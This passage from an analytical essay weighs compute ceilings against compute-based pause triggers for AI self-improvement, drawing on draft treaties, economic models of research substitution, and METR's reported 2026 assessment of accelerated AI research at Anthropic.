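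The draft would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training models across scattered clusters and on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved methods, so a new algorithm in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

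Enforcing a research ban would be harder than enforcing a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers, which might be enough to expose a large secret project. But according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting much attention.

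AI systems complicate this further because a government can't interview a model or track its employment. The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem by starting restrictions early. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research, so their treaty would let companies keep running them. They write that if AI could already automate much of its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive.

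That judgement looks less secure after the gains that Anthropic's researchers reported from Mythos Preview. A treaty that stopped large training runs tomorrow would leave models like Mythos Preview in use, and they could keep searching for better algorithms unless inspectors monitored what companies asked them to do. In the July 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues repeated that their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They also warned in the abstract that AI progress could make it less effective, and some of that progress seems to have happened.

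*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, deals with recursive self-improvement more directly. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its conditions are that no AI should improve another AI, and that AI systems should not be able to break out of their environments, should not be unbounded, and should have limited general intelligence. The ban on AIs improving other AIs would apply however much compute a company used. If AI agents discovered a more efficient training method on a small cluster, they would break this rule without coming near any limit on FLOP.

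The difficulty is deciding what counts as an AI improving an AI. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its defenders said the rule covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation instead of human programming, so it would not affect most software. A critic replied that it would still cover almost all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, because optimisation produces the weights of these models. The critic seems right about that. Read broadly, the rule would stop engineers at AI companies from using coding assistants to work on new models, a routine practice by 2026.

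A less drastic option is to restrict which models companies may use for AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This is a stricter version of the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's plan. Researchers would still have AI tools, but they would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next one.

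### Few proposals use compute as a signal

Some proposals use a compute limit as a trigger for stopping computation. Miotti would require governments to develop and test emergency plans for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Ansari's survey of hardware describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, in which tamper-proof chips stop automatically after a set number of operations. In both cases, crossing the limit means that one run has become too large, and neither proposal treats it as evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

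Under MIRI's draft treaty, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour in a model, the treaty's technical body could pause a whole class of training runs, including other developers' runs. The trigger would be what inspectors observed in the model, and compute would only determine which runs they monitored.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capability of frontier models, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The government would use the results to adjust its minimum requirements for how companies allocate compute.

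Some advocates of a halt oppose waiting for any signal. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a plan to pause later could easily start too late. Waiting would also mean more AI chips in the world and more time for governments to build secret facilities. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly advises governments against starting with smaller steps, partly because the situation may not become much clearer "before it's too late".

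This is a strong argument against waiting for one perfect warning, but a weaker one against using several imperfect warnings, which might give governments some notice even if none is reliable. It also helps explain why compute signals are so rare. People who think the danger is already clear want a compute ceiling now, and people who want to wait for evidence usually prefer evidence about what AI can do.

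### Why a ceiling can be less precise than a signal

A ceiling works as long as it is below the amount of compute at which self-improvement becomes possible, so whoever sets it doesn't need to know the exact amount. Suppose experts agree only that the first model able to drive self-improvement will take between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would work because it is below the whole range.

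Now suppose they want a signal instead, and put it in the middle of the range, at about 3 x 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The pause would then begin two and a half years too early if the true figure is 10^28, or two and a half years too late if it is 10^25. Lowering the signal would reduce the delay if the true figure is low, but would start the pause even earlier if it is high. No position rules out both errors, because nobody knows the true figure.

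The example also assumes that self-improvement begins when some training run reaches a particular size, which favors the signal. If better methods start it instead, the signal could fail to trigger, whatever level it is set at.

Better methods can also make a ceiling ineffective. If they reduce the compute needed for self-improvement from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^24 no longer prevents it. This is why Scher and colleagues combine the ceiling with a research ban and left a margin. When a threshold is used as a signal instead, a margin only makes it trigger sooner.

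### What a ceiling costs

The drawback of this tolerance is that a ceiling blocks every large model, including the harmless ones, without determining which, if any, are dangerous. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that developers will release about 135 new models above 10^25 FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. Each would use at least ten times the compute that the MIRI draft permits, so the draft's ceiling would prohibit them all.

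The MIRI draft would also restrict smaller projects. The developer of the European Commission's 600-million-parameter example, which took 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP, would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site and in writing. The draft's limit on improving existing models is even stricter. A company that used 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on an old model, as in the earlier example, would exceed that limit sixteenfold.

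To limit these drawbacks, the draft would let companies keep offering existing models to customers, and would let the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe. Some exceptions could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP. But for each one, someone would have to judge what a model will be able to do before it exists, and Scher and colleagues chose to use compute because that is difficult.

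They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that it comes only from models far above 10^24 FLOP, will find the drawbacks hard to justify. A signal appeals to such a person because it blocks nothing until it is triggered.

Raising the ceiling would also block less AI development. Most of the models in Kumar and Manning's forecast could probably go ahead under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and *Keep the Future Human* expects AI to remain an enormous industry under its caps. But this ceiling prevents self-improvement only if no model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP can drive it. Setting a higher ceiling therefore requires knowing more about the level of compute at which self-improvement begins, and a signal requires the same knowledge.

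## How does AI-driven research depend on compute?

Self-improvement may not begin at a particular level of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a loop in which better AI speeds up the search for better training methods. In their model, the loop can start to accelerate by itself even if every training run stays the same size.

Compute could still matter, because AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do. If nothing can replace those experiments, the supply of chips will determine how fast AI can improve itself.

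### The feedback loop

The model builds on an older one by the economist Charles Jones, in which humans do all the research. How quickly they improve algorithms depends on how many researchers there are and how good the algorithms already are. Earlier discoveries can speed up progress by giving researchers better tools, or slow it because the easiest ideas have already been found.

Economists measure such effects with elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a 1% rise in AI capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.7%, the elasticity is 0.7.

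Self-feedback is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to existing algorithmic efficiency. If it is above 1, doubling efficiency more than doubles the efficiency that researchers add each year. Efficiency then grows by a larger percentage each year, even if nobody hires more researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, self-feedback is well below 1, so companies need more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that self-feedback alone is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

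AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms and training compute together produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find further improvements. Those improvements make the next model more capable, even if its developer trains it with the same number of FLOP. To find the strength of this loop, they multiply the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency by the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

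self-feedback + core feedback > 1

Suppose self-feedback is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 1% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.7%. Core feedback is then 1 x 0.7 = 0.7, and adding self-feedback gives a total of 1.1. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%. If the speedup were only 0.5%, the total would be 0.9, and each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 7%.

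Training compute does not appear in the condition because the model holds it constant. Larger training runs would make AI more capable, but a company can get from 0.9 to 1.1 without them if its AI becomes more useful to its researchers.

The acceleration might also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. If a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient, the run still needs 51% of its original compute. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the same process can add almost nothing.

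Over a longer period, training compute would probably rise. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train even more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the research loop. The loops would also be a poor signal of acceleration, because AI companies pay for much of their computing with investors' money and can buy chips long before any acceleration starts.

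### A rough calibration

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI workers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

return to research x response of research effort to capability x response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points across existing models when training compute rises 2.7-fold. An equal gain in algorithmic efficiency is assumed to have the same effect. The response of research effort to capability must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

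To meet the condition, one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

By one estimate, the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. The estimate assumes that productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested (1.09^16 is about 4).

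The true gain may well be smaller, even apart from the doubts about the survey, because labour is only one part of research. A company whose researchers work four times as fast does not get four times as much research done.

However, 9% is an average, and recent points may have raised productivity more than early ones. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

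The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a 2026 estimate is that it grows tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples, the threshold would be about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows what someone would have to measure, but it is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

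### Could training compute still hold AI back?

The calibration assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, but they may not be. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few methods that work better in larger training runs. If so, a company that stopped enlarging its runs would get less from each new method.

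Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing. The company would then have to train larger models to keep improving, which would make it more likely to cross a training-compute threshold.

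Josephson writes in a guest article for Epoch AI that a crux of the debate is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, AI workers can search for them with little compute. If researchers can recognise a good method only by trying it at large scale, the search will take much more compute and be easier to detect.

The evidence from past methods may be misleading, though, because companies may have found methods that suit large runs as a result of their runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that limited training compute would give every company a reason to look for such methods.

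### The experimental bottleneck

Even if training runs can stay the same size, AI research may run short of compute for experiments, because it consists largely of trying things. A million AI workers might produce a million ideas in a day, but if the company has only enough chips to test a hundred, most will have to wait.

How much compute limits AI-driven research depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or stop failing runs early. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute measures how easily one can replace the other. The two are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute when they are substitutes, but when they are complements, the scarce input limits how much the other can contribute.

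Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for this:

research effort = [w x K^((s-1)/s) + (1-w) x L^((s-1)/s)]^(s/(s-1))

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, w is the weight on compute, and s is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that the weights are equal and that K and L both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Then AI workers raise L to 100 while K stays the same. If s is 0.5, research effort becomes

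1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

If s is 2, it becomes

(0.5 x √1 + 0.5 x √100)^2 = 5.5^2 ≈ 30

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. When s is below 1, research effort also has a ceiling that it cannot exceed, however much labour is added. Tom Davidson calculates these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the table lists them alongside the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour.

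| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, then without more chips, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make research only about six times as fast. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

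Whitfill and Wu reach a similar conclusion for any elasticity below 1. With experimental compute fixed, research effort cannot pass its ceiling, so an explosion would require each discovery to make the next one proportionally easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A pause trigger can take effect before an explosion, though. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, the hundredfold increase in labour doubles research effort with no increase in compute.

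### What spending at four companies shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, training compute and the price of renting chips for OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. They compared relative prices with compute per researcher and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute appeared to be strong substitutes.

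Useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, so they then tried a version that counts experiments instead of FLOP. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity was -0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

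With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by about 35 under the baseline estimate and would not raise it under the other estimate.

The estimates conflict because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, which usually means buyers are substituting the cheaper input for something else. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in experiments, companies spent a larger share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't easily replace it.

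Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

The data probably can't settle the question. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which should make the fit look closer than it is. Their data stop in 2024, before AI workers did much research, so the data only show how companies replaced human labour with compute.

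### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is a poor guide to AI research. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI could provide smarter and faster ones. A survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought gives a rough estimate of how much ability matters. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

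One argument is that a fixed supply of chips can run a growing number of experiments. If researchers find a way to train models with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. Both inputs to research, labor and experiments, then grow without any new chips.

A sceptic can reply that the experiments must be close to the size of the largest training runs. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though companies can run far fewer of these experiments than they could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that progress does not depend only on near-frontier experiments. But the number of AI researchers grew enormously over the same period, which may have hidden a bottleneck.

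He also argues that research methods would change. When a factory suddenly gets more workers, the new workers may have to queue for machines at first. Over time the owner can reorganise production to make use of them, so long-run estimates of the elasticity are closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks instead of years. This is possible, but nobody has seen it happen.

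Another argument relies on intuition. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI progress ten times as fast, so he rejects any elasticity that implies a lower ceiling. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling instead.

He estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 6 to 10, and the bottleneck becomes important only later. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithmic progress will raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without additional hardware.

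In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They assumed an elasticity of 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably a little high.

Compute still limits research even if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort at AI companies. If so, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. This weight on compute cuts the effective return to research about threefold, according to the summary, which puts it below the level needed for an explosion. Davidson is more optimistic partly because his examples give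 compute a weight of one-half.

### More AI workers on the same chips

If experiments are not a bottleneck, the next constraint may be the chips that run the AI workers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of inference compute. AI can still produce more research by learning to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it already performs, which he calls efficiency.

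He separates the two because many weak researchers may not be able to replace a strong one. In simpler models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if both capability and efficiency improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

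For AI-driven research to keep accelerating on a fixed amount of compute, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double AI's efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at 0.92 per year on a logarithmic scale, and research labour at 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, which means each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the requirement. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so it could also be below the required value of 1.

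For capability, he starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, and estimates how much of the remaining human work each increase in task length would automate. His estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the condition again requires at least 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs.

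The chips never change in these simulations. AI labour grows because each AI worker needs less compute, so a compute trigger based on measuring chip use would miss the growth. A company could double the output of its AI workforce without using more inference compute.

Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should focus on efficiency. At his central estimate, reducing the return by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but at the top of his interval the reduction would have to be about 60%. It is also unclear how a government would limit efficiency without restricting research itself, which MIRI's draft treaty would do.

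His model leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It therefore describes what could happen if AI workers had enough compute to run all the experiments they needed. Progress could be much slower if they didn't.

### Where the research compute goes

Training-compute thresholds miss most of the computation in AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs for models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The estimate combines reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch's own estimates of what the final runs cost.

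Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of language models. The exact split is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the press report behind the OpenAI figures listed $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but did not make clear what the categories covered.

Those categories probably explain why Whitfill and Wu used a 1:3 ratio of experimental to training compute. If the $3 billion included trial runs and models that OpenAI never released, much of it was experimental compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that experiments and other research used nine times as much compute as final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. Using a different ratio would not change their elasticity estimates if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

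Neither estimate shows how much compute companies use to run AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on this and found none. The closest thing is OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start of that period.

The share of research spending that goes on running AI workers may be important. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating how strongly research effort responds to capability by multiplying this share by the value of better workers relative to more workers. Older data suggest that one extra index point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI workers. For the response to reach the 0.15 needed for self-sustaining acceleration, AI workers would therefore have to account for at least half of all research spending.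 Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, but OpenAI's statement suggests that it can change quickly.

Spending more on AI agents does not always produce much more research. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run and one kind of task, so they are weak evidence about research in general, but they do show how a company could use far more inference compute without getting much more research.

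### A limit on total research compute

An obvious response is to limit the total compute a company uses for research, including final training runs, experiments and AI workers. This would cover the 90% of OpenAI's research compute that went to work other than final training runs in 2024. It would also remove some disputes about how to count compute, because a company would gain less by calling a training run an experiment.

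The limit would have to be much higher than the thresholds in current laws. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume ($70 million for 10^26 FLOP), OpenAI's $5 billion would have bought about 7 x 10^27 FLOP in 2024, which is 70 times the threshold in the California and New York laws.

Tracking a company's total compute could easily miss the arrival of AI researchers, because they might not cause a noticeable jump. For example, running 100,000 copies of a model with 500 billion active parameters for a year, at 100 tokens per second each, would take about 3 x 10^26 FLOP. That is less than 5% of OpenAI's estimated total for 2024.

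Total compute would also rise for other reasons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure includes serving customers, but if research compute grows at a similar rate, it will soon trigger a fixed limit whether or not AI is doing the research.

A threshold could instead be based on AI workers' share of research compute. At OpenAI, that share rose 100-fold within six months, far too large a change to mistake for ordinary growth. Such a threshold might give a useful early warning, but a company could cross it by wasting compute on unproductive agents, or stay below it by making its agents more efficient. The level would also be hard to set without public data on what share is normal.

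A ceiling on research compute is easier to justify than the use of compute as a signal. If labour and experiments are complements, limiting the chips available for research would limit AI-driven progress even with unlimited AI workers. If they are substitutes, the ceiling would still slow research but might not prevent it from accelerating. A government's ability to prevent acceleration with a ceiling would therefore depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

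A compute ceiling would be less effective against companies that copy others' discoveries. As Epoch AI points out, if most of the compute for a new model goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns this can get similar results with a fraction of the compute. It could therefore use the leading company's discoveries while staying well under the same ceiling.

Verification would be harder than for training compute. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total computing capacity fairly well, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI using the electric power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. But companies also rent capacity from one another, so the owner of the chips may not be the company doing the research. Epoch AI reports, for example, that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

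Even an accurate total of a company's compute includes the chips that serve customers. The company could move some of those chips to AI research without changing its power use or chip count. An inspector with enough access to the company's records to notice the move could also look at what the AI workers had achieved, which is closer to what the parties to a pause agreement need to know.

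## Did training compute reveal the acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026?

METR had roughly this kind of access to Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. So a trigger based on training compute would probably have missed the change. Whether it would have missed the start of self-improvement depends on what caused the change, and METR was much less sure of the cause.

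### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it.

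*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, employee surveys and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR and did some of the analysis, so the work was not wholly independent, although METR believes these researchers know more than anyone else about measuring acceleration at the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) explains that METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

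The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, which would put the earlier rate at about 15 points a year.

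The chart includes three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models make the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz acknowledges that with released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large step with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the old rate.

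### Several ranges for one speed-up

METR's estimates have several ranges, and press accounts give different ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much the result changes with the method, and Infobae compares that result with an earlier figure from Anthropic.

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 | thezvi |
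| Index growth since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | thezvi |
| Index growth under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| Index growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Infobae |

The 95% interval accounts for scatter in the scores but assumes METR's method is sound. Changing the method gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that, overall, it "would not be surprised" by a true figure nearer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR reached it by judgement rather than calculation.

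Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the alternative methods gave a result near 2, so an estimate as low as 1.1 seems to need unusual choices. The 1.4 figure is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the speed-up could end once it has no more of other companies' methods to match.

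Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

### Why faster compute growth was not the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup in Anthropic's progress, and it was more definite about this than about most of its other findings. Anthropic could still have been using more compute each year. A company that uses four times as much compute each year is scaling steadily, and its scaling accelerates only if that multiple rises, say to eight.

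METR had not expected a large acceleration, according to a German translation of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on growing compute, so a large acceleration would require some other input to increase a great deal. METR's staff now mostly think that something like this happened.

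If compute growth did not change, algorithms must have improved much faster than the index suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year. Effective compute, their product, then grows 16-fold:

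4 x 4 = 16

Progress at twice that rate means that effective compute grows 16-fold every six months, or 256-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

256 / 4 = 64 = 4^3

Algorithmic efficiency would now grow as much in one year as it used to in three. Cotra herself estimates that it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.

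Research labour would have to increase even more. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or a factor of 4 to 9. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, labour has to grow by the cube of that gain, or a factor of 8 to 27. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her rough estimate of the labour gain needed at present is a factor of 10, close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

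### What a compute trigger would have done

A rule that triggers when a company's training compute grows unusually fast probably would not have triggered at Anthropic. A very sensitive rule might have, because METR's finding allows for some change in compute growth, though not enough to explain the acceleration.

A pause rule with a fixed compute threshold would have been triggered eventually, because training compute kept growing. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, speculates from the company's total compute supply that the model took about 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly in line with the long-run trend. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic by March 2026. At fourfold growth a year, a company on that trend would have passed 10^26 FLOP about 20 months earlier, in the middle of 2024. If the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New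 York laws had been used to trigger a pause, the pause would therefore have started more than a year before the acceleration.

On these figures, a limit of 10^27 would have worked better. It would have triggered in early 2026, a few months after the acceleration began. But it would have triggered at the same time if Anthropic's researchers had been working without any AI, so anyone who chose that number in 2024 would have been lucky.

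These results come from one company over one year, and they do not show that compute is unimportant. In the example with fourfold growth, freezing training compute would cut the growth in effective compute from 256-fold a year to 64-fold. Progress would then be 1.5 times as fast as before the acceleration, instead of twice as fast. A ceiling on training compute could therefore have slowed Anthropic down, even though tracking training compute would not have revealed the acceleration. The slowdown might have been larger if some of the new methods worked only in larger runs.

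The finding also does not cover other kinds of compute, which grew alongside training compute. A rule based on spending on AI agents might have been triggered. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that daily AI spending by a heavy user among the company's researchers doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500. This estimate is for OpenAI, so it does not show what happened at Anthropic.

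Compute growth might also track progress better at other companies. If Pachocki is right that OpenAI's acceleration came mainly from investment, a training-compute trigger might have fired there, but the cause would have had little to do with AI improving itself.

METR found no convincing sign that training compute, experimental compute, data or a shortage of algorithmic improvements would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a tight experimental bottleneck, at least for now. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received new information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

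### Was AI the cause?

If AI did not cause the acceleration, it was correct that a compute trigger did not fire. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Progress on the index rose from 1 to 1.9, so by that estimate, Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

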